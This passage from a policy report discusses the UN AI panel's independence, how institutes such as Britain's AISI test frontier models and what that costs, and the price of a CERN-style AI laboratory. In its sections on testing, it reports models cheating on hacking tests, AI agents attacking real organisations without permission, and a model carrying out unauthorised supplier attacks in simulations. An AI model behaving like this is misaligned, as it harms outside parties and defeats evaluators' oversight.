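| Time taken by the 2026 report | About four months | About a year |
| Pages before the references | 46 | About 156 |
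| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military | Risks that arise in the most capable AI systems |

The two projects share people. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Several people from Mila worked on the UN report. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The UN panel probably had much less reading to do because it could draw on the safety report's recent review of the research.

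Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the second edition of their safety report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. The first edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well. Britain's delegate still asked in June how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the safety report.

Duplication is probably a smaller worry than the reports' lack of independence. The two reports have the same chair and rely on some of the same work, so their agreement gives a government less reason to trust a conclusion than if two separate groups of scientists had reached it from the same evidence.

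### Is the UN panel independent?

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the UN panel has not shown that it is independent. They say outsiders have no way to check, though they do not allege that anyone has captured the panel. The UN has named the donors without giving amounts or conditions. Each member has to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

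Other international bodies differ in how much they disclose about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

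Such rules would apply to several panel members. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and their biographies list Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A fifth member is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models. A sixth co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish technology company. These six make up 15% of the panel.

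A decent argument for including industry employees is that a panel with nobody who has worked inside an AI company might misread the evidence that companies choose to release. But these members' salaries come from the industry they are assessing. Oweke adds that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. The International AI Safety Report gets some of the same expertise at less risk by asking companies to comment on drafts that other people write.

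One of the donors has a financial interest too. Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian that the Daily Caller News Foundation, an American conservative news outlet, quoted. The UN panel's report discusses Anthropic's models and their hacking ability, so its findings could affect the company's reputation and the rules it faces. Without knowing the size of the shareholding or of the donation, nobody outside can judge whether this conflict is trivial or serious. (Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues.)

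The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The admission is significant because the UN had presented independence as one of the panel's main qualities, but it does not show that a donor changed a finding.

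The co-chairs had defended the panel in June, after the European Union asked how it manages members' links to technology companies. Ressa replied that everyone with a stake in AI takes an interest in the panel, but that this is not the same as interfering with it. She said that members update their disclosures throughout their terms, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents.

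These precautions are reasonable against a company that tries to influence a draft. They do little to answer Tucker and colleagues, because they all operate out of public view, and confidentiality makes outside checking harder. Publishing the declarations and how much each donor gave would take almost no effort and settle much of the argument.

Some of the other criticisms have better answers. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they can with the climate panel's summaries. Under the UN's published account of the panel, governments have no power to approve the text. Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report plays down disagreement among its authors. The panel had a way to record dissent, but no member used it. The members may have agreed, or they may have already removed whatever they disagreed about. Ressa's remark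 about the floor and the ceiling suggests that they removed at least some disputed material.

The more expensive proposed remedies would change the panel's structure. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's gift is tied to a particular product, and want the panel's science clearly separated from the UN's digital office. The panel could go further and employ its own secretariat. If it hired 21 people full-time at $150,000 each, salaries alone would cost about $3.2 million a year. Borrowed staff cost the panel much less, but they remain employees of agencies that have their own views on AI policy.

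Oweke argues that a panel loses scientific credibility if governments are too closely involved and loses its audience if they have no part in it. Developing countries wanted governments to give the AI panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence it. The richer countries largely prevailed. The panel therefore avoids the expense of approval sessions, but officials also have no draft that they are obliged to read.

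The June briefing was a partial substitute, and governments there expressed different ideas of the panel's job. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China hoped the recommendations would be practical. India wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and not prescribe policy. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because, if it did, governments would quickly turn it into a political body.

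### What researchers had proposed

In 2024, before the UN panel existed, a group that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convened with Oxford researchers proposed dividing the work to reconcile scientific quality with political acceptance. The UN would lead a broad assessment involving many countries, and a separate, independent group of scientists would study the risks of advanced AI in more depth. The two panels of 2026 come close to that plan, but they are less separate than their formal structure suggests because one man chairs the second panel and co-chairs the first.

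The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's later *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* centres the panel on a committee of scientists and technical experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The Secretary-General would propose the members after an open call, as happened in 2025, but an advisory council would approve them. Companies and civil society would each have their own council to advise the committee. Each working group, which would study a particular subject, could include up to three experts with industry ties.

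Under these rules, the employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce could not have joined the central committee, but they could have contributed their knowledge through a working group. This would have avoided much of the later dispute over members' jobs, though not the questions about donors. On the UN panel, however, the same 40 people sit in the working groups, write the text and approve the final report.

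The extra layers would need more people, and the Oxford timetable would need even more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that each working group produce a report and then an update six months later, with the committee using the early findings to draft the annual report. Groups could also publish special reports on urgent subjects. Drafts would come out as soon as a working group had approved them, much as the UN panel's unedited brief did in September.

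With seven working groups, the Oxford timetable would mean 14 documents a year in addition to the annual report. The UN panel published one preliminary report and one brief between March and September 2026, and its members were already giving more time than they had expected. To follow the Oxford timetable, the panel would probably need paid writers or more volunteers, as well as a budget that does not depend on four donors.

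## What does a body need if it tests AI models itself?

A testing institute needs people who can build tests and interpret the results, enough compute to run each test many times, and access to companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026 and a planned budget of £60 million for the financial year that began in April, about nine times what the climate panel's trust fund spent in 2025. AISI can hire staff and buy compute, but its access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them. In 2026 the White House reportedly decided to block that access, then reversed the decision.

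### How an institute tests a model

| Step | Specialist staff | Compute | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get access | Negotiators and security staff | Little | Essential, unless the developer has published the weights |
| Choose or build tasks | Experts in the subject, such as hacking or biology | Little | Not needed |
| Find the model's best performance | Engineers | Many trial runs | Needed if the developer has to relax the model's refusals |
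| Run the test | A few engineers | Usually the largest share | Access has to last until the end |
| Score the results | Experts who check the grading | Some, if another model does the grading | Not needed |
| Report the uncertainty | Statisticians | Little | Possible, if the access agreement limits publication |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and test it on their own computers. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, so testers need at least black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and see its outputs. Before the model's release, only the developer can grant this access. If it does so a week before launch, testers have only that week to test the model before release.

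Staff then have to define what they are measuring. NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, describes this stage in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Staff can build a task around "finding and exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar program without human help", whereas "skill at hacking" would be too vague. The more specific definition also limits what they can claim afterwards.

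A testing body can often use an existing public test, which saves months of work. But a model's training data may include the questions, and nearly all leading models now score close to the maximum on some tests. Writing new tasks and keeping them private avoids both problems but takes experts' time. AISI built its own networks for its simulated network attacks.

Before the main run, engineers look for the conditions in which the model performs best, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a task because the tester worded the request badly or gave it no tools, in which case the result shows little about what a determined attacker could do with the model. But if engineers keep adjusting their instructions until the model does well on the test questions, the score may not hold for any others. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

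The main run repeats every task, because a model can give a different answer each time. Scoring is simple when the task is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators often have another model grade long written answers, and people then check a sample of its grades.

Staff may need to check how a model reached an answer even when the answer is correct. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability. A success rate means little until somebody has read how the model succeeded, and an attempt of many million tokens leaves a very long record to read. AISI has released software that helps staff find the parts worth checking, but people still have to judge what they see.

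The last step is to estimate how much of a result could be luck. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, puts its true success rate between about 11% and 60%. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives a range of about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap so much that ten attempts per version do not alone establish that the newer version is better at this attack. Only the newer version completed the second simulation, which strengthens the case that it is better.

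### What one evaluation costs in compute

The cost of running a test is the number of tasks multiplied by the repetitions of each task, the tokens used per attempt and the price per token. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) considers a large but realistic set of tests with 200 subjects, 1,000 questions per subject and five repetitions of each question, which requires a million answers from one model. If each answer uses 2,000 tokens, the model uses 2 billion tokens in total, which cost $20,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

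The table compares that with the simulated attack, where AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All the costs use the same assumed price.

| Test | Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 questions, five times each | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 billion | $20,000 |
| One simulated attack, 10 times | 10 | Up to 100 million | Up to 1 billion | Up to $10,000 |
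| One simulated attack, 80 times | 80 | Up to 100 million | Up to 8 billion | Up to $80,000 |

Ten runs of one attack therefore cost half as much as a million short answers. The last row has 80 attempts because estimating a success rate of 30% to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly that many. An institute that wanted this precision when testing ten models a year on ten simulations each would need 8,000 attempts, costing up to $8 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £6 million, or a tenth of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

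Real prices differ widely between models, and developers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes. An attempt that succeeds or stops early also uses fewer tokens. But the sums leave out elicitation, which takes many additional runs.

Giving the model fewer tokens per attempt saves money but can hide its abilities, as it would have with Mythos Preview. AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that low limits hide the abilities of the newest models most. A tester on a tight budget could miss a danger that an attacker with more money would find.

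### Stopping early without losing precision

Cutting the number of repetitions is safer. Evaluators usually fix this number in advance and apply it to every question, even those the model always gets right. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free program that determines during the test when more repetitions would add too little to be worth running.

The evaluator first chooses how precise the result must be, for example a range five percentage points wide. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range in which the model's true score probably lies. Once the range for a question is narrow enough, the program stops repeating that question. It does the same for groups of questions, using a statistical model that combines their results while allowing some questions to be harder than others. It can also stop when the range is barely shrinking. If neither happens, the test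 runs to its planned end.

Tests need more attempts when successes are rare. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 90% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, yet an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target, so the test runs longer.

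Pilditch tried Optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned attempts. He ran every attempt while the program recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the full and shortened results without running the model twice. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, 81% on average. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

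An 81% saving would cut the cost of the $20,000 test to about $3,800. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the larger test repeats each question only five times, compared with Pilditch's ten, and so has fewer wasted attempts to remove.

The evidence is also weaker for the most expensive tests. The nine settings used public sets of questions and writing tasks, with models such as GPT-4o that were well behind the frontier by 2026. They did not include long simulated attacks, where ten attempts are too few to give a precise answer. None had a success rate low enough to trigger the extra caution, though Pilditch checked that feature separately. AISI argues that optstop is worth using on long tasks because each attempt is so expensive that it helps to remove even a few.

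Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues also argue, in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, that fixed-size tests either waste compute or give unreliable results, because different decisions require different amounts of evidence. A company choosing between two models may need to know only which one is better, while a government deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know how often it succeeds.

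### Britain's staff, budget and computers

AISI, the largest government team of its kind, said in a June 2026 advertisement for a new director that it had about 200 people. More than 100 were technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. The rest, almost half of the total, work on policy, operations, national security and other areas rather than building and running tests.

In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI), set out a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). AISI was still advertising £66 million a year in June 2026. At either level, a flat cash budget buys less each year as wages rise and tests get longer.

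In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year. By then AISI had moved into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, closer to the centre of government, as Computer Weekly reported in July.

Staff probably take up a little under half of the original £60 million. The director's advertised salary started at £100,000, plus a pension contribution of £28,970. If the average employee costs £130,000, roughly the director's starting package, 200 people cost £26 million. This leaves £34 million for compute, research grants, offices and everything else. The average could be lower, since many staff are junior to the director, but AISI has to recruit engineers whom AI companies also want. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach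 Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has attracted leading technical people despite paying less than the private sector.

AISI uses grants to pay for work that its own staff don't do. Its Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, or roughly £450,000 each on average. Some of the money comes from partners rather than AISI's budget.

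AISI's compute is harder to value. AISI has priority access to national computers on which Britain is spending more than £1.5 billion, but that programme serves many users, and AISI's share may be small. These computers are useful for research and for testing open-weight models. To test a closed model, a tester has to buy tokens from the company that developed it or accept them for free.

Such gifts can be large. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that the Treasury announced in the same package, is due to receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to twice the government's own £100 million contribution. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since they supply the service themselves. But an institute that relied on credits to test the donors' models would struggle to replace that support after a dispute with the donors.

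Testing dangerous abilities also requires a secure environment, with isolated computers and people to monitor them. AISI had to spend more on this in 2026 after AI agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI described the resulting security changes in October. These costs will probably rise as models become more capable.

### What other governments have spent

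Several other institutes have published budgets, though many of the figures are old. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) collects most of the figures below.

| Institute | Published figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AISI | £60 million planned for the year | 2026/27 |
| United Kingdom, AISI | About 200 staff | June 2026 |
| United States | $10 million | 2024/25 |
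| United States | About a dozen staff | October 2024 |
| European Union, AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Reported in October 2024 |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up | 2022 |
| Canada | C$50 million in total | April 2024 |

Japan's and France's funding was unclear in 2024. India had no such institute at the time, but people there were debating one that would look at health, education and farming as well as safety.

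The sums are hard to compare. The EU's AI Office regulates the whole European market for AI, so only part of its money pays for testing. Singapore funded its centre two years before giving it the role of a safety institute. The figures can also become outdated quickly. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed Britain's funding as £100 million until 2030. A year later, the government was planning to spend £306 million between 2025/26 and 2029/30, before the extra £120 million was added.

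Setting up an office is also easier than learning to test a frontier model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Public information may miss secret work by intelligence agencies. Still, the finding is consistent with the budgets. A government can appoint a director and publish a strategy for a few million dollars, but a team that can build its own cyber simulations costs far more.

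A small institute can save money by choosing its tests carefully. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it. They can then start with a quick, cheap test and pay for a longer one only if the first result is worrying. This works if the cheap test is sensitive enough, but AISI's experience with token limits suggests that it may not be, at least for AI agents that work on long tasks.

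### The international network

The institutes share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

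The members took the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Dropping "safety" suited a group whose members want different things from it, since governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to count a model's mistakes. After the meeting, the US standards agency NIST (2026) promised that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member, would keep advocating in the network for both American interests and better measurement.

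The network holds meetings alongside large AI conferences, which probably saves on travel because many of the researchers would be there anyway. At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers that individual members wrote for the meeting. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI products rather than bare models, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should publish. Canada generally favours openness but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

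### Joint tests

The network has run joint exercises on languages and on AI agents. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both of them.

The languages exercise tested how well models follow safety rules when people write to them in different languages. Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A single institute would struggle to do this well because it would need people who could translate each request without changing its meaning and recognise a harmful answer in every language. In a joint exercise, each country can supply people who speak its languages.

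The agents exercise, which AISI and Australia announced in July 2025, covered fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they plan, use tools and take many steps, so two attempts at the same task can proceed quite differently. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the exercise aimed to develop better, shared ways to test agents. Both exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so a government should not treat either as a judgement on whether a particular model is safe.

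Teams that give the same test to the same model can easily get different scores. One team may allow more tokens, word its instructions better or mark more strictly. A grading model that works well in English might also misjudge answers in Kiswahili. Under the network's guide, all teams should always score in the same way, using the same criteria and graders. The guide allows instructions and settings to vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since wording that suits one model may hold another back.

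If two institutes jointly test a model and report success rates of 40% and 55%, the gap could come from their engineers' skill at eliciting the model's abilities. Using identical instructions would bring the results closer together, but both institutes might then underestimate the model. To find the cause of the gap, the teams would have to exchange their instructions and records and run each other's versions of the test, which takes staff time from institutes that may have a dozen people.

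Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely than the rest of the network. In April 2024 they agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyber attacks than the leading closed American models.

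Open-weight models like Kimi K3 are the easiest for governments to test together, because neither their developer nor its government can withhold them. But they are somewhat behind the frontier. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would therefore learn about a new danger months after it appeared in closed models.

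### Access by consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament in March 2026, described the institute's testing as a collaboration with leading developers that helps them find and reduce risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Companies have a reason to take part, since they get free work from a skilled team that also has contacts in the intelligence services.

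A friendly relationship with developers can give a testing body more than access to the model. AISI says that developers give it privileged access to how they build their systems, which helps it influence their safety decisions. A company facing a hostile inspector might hand over only what the law requires.

Critics of the early institutes worried that closeness to industry would compromise their impartiality, as Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024. An institute that embarrasses a company may lose access to its next model. AISI has still published unwelcome findings. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This is good evidence that AISI does not suppress every unflattering finding, though outsiders cannot know what it might have left out.

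The more serious weakness is that a testing body may need a government's permission as well as the company's consent. In October 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited Telegraph reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government. Britain had the staff and money throughout, so a change in US policy could matter more to a testing institute outside the United States than a large budget cut.

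### Access by law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover for companies above €500 million.

| | Britain's AISI | European Commission |
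|---|---|---|
| Why a company cooperates | Goodwill, free testing and reputation | Legal duty |
| If it refuses | The institute cannot test a closed model | Fines or restrictions on its sales in the EU |
| Main weakness | A company or its government can end the access | A company can delay or cancel its European launch |

The Commission can respond to a refusal with legal power, but that power works best on a company that wants to sell in Europe. It is weaker before a model reaches the market, when AISI does some of its most valuable tests. A company could also release a model elsewhere first, in which case European testers would study it only after people in other countries had begun using it.

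Even with a legal order granting access to a model, the Commission still needs engineers who know how to elicit the model's best performance and notice when it has cheated. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be sound in themselves, apply to the real world and give the same result when repeated. Meeting this high standard takes the same experts and repeated runs as a voluntary test, as well as lawyers.

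Britain could keep its collaborations and add a legal right to test models sold in the country. Companies might then be less open about their unfinished work, but they would find it harder to withdraw. A British law would not, however, stop the US government from forbidding a company to share an unreleased model. If that happened, the company would have to disobey one government or the other, and most of the leading developers have their staff and computers in the United States.

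## What would a central AI laboratory cost in money, staff and computing power?

A central laboratory that trains frontier models would cost €31.5 billion over its first three years, according to *CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. That is about €10.5 billion a year, roughly seven times what CERN spends. The laboratory would have 3,000 staff and 400,000 AI chips. One that did only safety research might cost about 4% as much, provided AI companies let its researchers study their models.

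### What CERN costs and who pays

CERN, where physicists collide beams of particles to study what matter is made of, spent CHF 1,398 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Staff accounted for CHF 573 million, or 41% of the total. CERN also put CHF 60 million into its pension fund, a type of cost that builds up at a permanent laboratory but that a short project avoids.

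Member states supplied CHF 1,228 million of the year's income. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) ties each state's share to its average national income over three years. For 2026, CERN set Germany's payment at CHF 252 million, Britain's at CHF 186 million and Estonia's at CHF 2 million. A state that joins later also pays towards equipment the others have already bought. Slovenia, which became the 25th member in 2025, owed an extra CHF 4.1 million for this.

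CERN's highest authority is its council, which has two delegates from each member state, one representing the government and one representing the country's scientists. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each state has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, though the council tries to get close to unanimity. The budget needs approval from two-thirds of the states voting. Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's, although Germany pays about 120 times more.

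Large contributors have more weight in CERN's finance committee, which advises the council. To recommend the 2025 annual report, the committee needed a majority of states that also paid at least 51% of the contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58%, so the four could have blocked the recommendation. A separate committee of scientists judges proposed experiments, and CERN picks its members for their scientific standing, regardless of nationality. The laboratory is run by a director-general, whom the council usually appoints for five years. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

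CERN had 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 users, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025 Appendices* (2026). The users are mostly physicists employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. If the average user spends a quarter of the working year on CERN's experiments, users supply more labour than the staff do. CERN's accounts don't include users' salaries, just as the climate panel's accounts don't include its authors' salaries.

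### The price of the collider

CERN's main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the cost of materials at CHF 4,332 million, including CERN's share of the detectors and computing. An older CERN cost table adds CHF 1,224 million for the people who built the machine and its underground areas, for a total of about CHF 5.6 billion. Other institutions paid for most of the detectors. CERN built the ring in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier collider, so a similar machine on a new site would have cost more.

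The council approved the collider in December 1994. Construction ran from 1996 to 2008, and the first beam went round the ring in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged part of the ring, which delayed the first collisions until November 2009. The machine is now closed for an upgrade until about mid-2030, after which CERN plans to run it for at least another decade.

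No company was building a rival to the collider, so governments could spread its cost over more than ten years, and the finished machine will be useful for about 30 years. An AI laboratory couldn't count on either advantage. A cluster that took 15 years to produce its first result would be many chip generations out of date.

### How the €31.5 billion adds up

Juijn and colleagues wrote their plan after Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for Europe to pool its resources for AI as it had for CERN. They wanted the laboratory to match the leading companies' computing power by 2026, and estimated that it would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips.

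The table recalculates each cost from their stated assumptions and sets it beside the figure they published.

| Item over three years | Assumption | Recalculated cost | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13.00 billion | €13 billion |
| Links between chips | 28% of the chip cost within racks, 15% between racks | €5.59 billion | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.58 billion | €6.5 billion |
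| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.50 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €0.86 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | Fixed sum | €1.00 billion | €1 billion |
| Total | | €31.53 billion | €31.5 billion |

The published electricity figure is too high for the stated price, and the figure for links is too low. The two errors nearly cancel out, so the total is still about right. An electricity bill of €1.5 billion would correspond to a price of about €0.12 per kilowatt-hour.

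The laboratory would use 4.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, more than three times as much as CERN, which uses about 1.3 TWh. Its computing equipment draws 470 megawatts at full load. Juijn and colleagues assume that the equipment runs at 80% of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter. These two adjustments cancel out, so the average draw is also 470 megawatts, or 12.35 TWh over three years. At full load, the laboratory and its cooling would need 588 megawatts.

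Spread over three years, €31.5 billion is €10.5 billion a year, or CHF 9.8 billion at CHF 0.93 to the euro. That is seven times CERN's spending in 2025. The chips alone would cost nearly three times as much as the materials for the collider, without adjusting for inflation since it was built.

The laboratory's average annual cost over the first three years overstates its later annual cost, because it includes €24.5 billion for construction and equipment. Staff, electricity and other running costs come to €2.3 billion a year, about one and a half times CERN's budget. If the laboratory replaced its chips and their links every five years and its buildings every twenty, it would have to set aside another €3.9 billion a year, bringing its long-run cost to about €6.3 billion a year, or four times CERN's budget.

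On CERN's 2026 scale of contributions, Germany would owe about €2.1 billion of the initial €10.5 billion a year, and Estonia about €18 million. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a little over €95 billion for seven years, or €13.6 billion a year, so the laboratory would cost more than three-quarters of the programme's yearly budget. Juijn and colleagues rule out diverting existing EU money on this scale. They suggest that EU members borrow jointly, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, or that governments and companies share the cost.

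### One place for people, a few for machines

The researchers would all work in one city. Juijn and colleagues argue that AI specialists are too scarce to spread out, and that people exchange ideas faster when they work in the same place. The city would need good transport, an existing community of AI researchers and enough attractions to persuade foreigners to move there.

The computers would be elsewhere, at one to five sites with plenty of land and steady power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and long distances slow this exchange. With five sites, each would have 40,000 superchips, which Juijn and colleagues thought was enough to train a model like those the leading companies were developing in 2024.

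The first plan left most governance questions open. Its sequel from the same think tank, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposed giving ultimate control to a board of member states. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing AI systems. The founding members would be the EU and its close economic partners, together with trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later with fewer rights, which would keep sensitive technology among the founders.

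The laboratory would be a joint undertaking, a legal form that the EU provides for shared research programmes and uses for EuroHPC, which runs Europe's public supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues also borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme directors have wide freedom to fund outside teams. Some of the laboratory's directors would fund outside teams in the same way, while its own staff would handle work that needs secrecy or close daily contact.

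### The cost of keeping secrets

CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory could hardly promise the same, because anyone who copied the weights of a dangerous model could use it.

Juijn and colleagues propose two tiers of protection. They use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale ranks attackers by their resources, from about $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for the best-equipped governments. Most of the laboratory's research would have light protection, at levels 1 and 2. Models with dangerous abilities, some defensive technology and a unit that collects reports of AI risks would have level 3 or 4. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers.

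Juijn and colleagues expected a laboratory of this size to face attackers with $1 million to $10 million to spend. That seems low for a target worth €31.5 billion. Even a $1 billion operation would cost a hostile government less than 3% of what the laboratory cost its members. They accept that security level 5 may become necessary as the models improve, but their budget has no separate line for security. The money for it would have to come from the €1 billion for other running costs, which also covers maintenance and administration.

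### Are the 2024 assumptions still good?

Juijn and colleagues' estimate of the price per unit of computing has held up well. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these chips, so the best check is the cost of a whole data centre. In September 2025, OpenAI and its partners described Stargate, their American data-centre project, as a $500 billion commitment for 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Juijn and colleagues budgeted $28 billion (at $1.15 to the euro) for 588 megawatts, or $48 billion per gigawatt.

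A laboratory ordering in late 2026 could also choose newer chips, because Nvidia has since released successors to the GB200. If each superchip cost more than €65,000, the links would cost more too, because the plan sets their price as a percentage of the chips' price. Every 10% increase in the price of a superchip would add about €1.9 billion, or 6%, to the total. A 50% increase would bring the total to almost €41 billion, though newer chips would also provide more computing power.

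The number of chips is much more outdated. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips based on companies' plans in 2024, when OpenAI and xAI each expected to have a site with 100,000 by the following year. Google had already ordered at least 400,000, in addition to millions of chips of its own design. The proposed laboratory's 588 megawatts would be about 6% of Stargate's planned capacity.

The gap between the laboratory's budget and company spending has grown even wider. The laboratory's €10.5 billion a year is about $12 billion. Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centres every quarter in 2024, and in January 2025 it announced $80 billion for the year. In February 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, about 15 times the laboratory's annual budget. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in research, since a large share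 of the companies' computers serve paying customers. But a company can move those computers to research when it needs to, and the laboratory would have no such reserve.

### Three laboratories with one name

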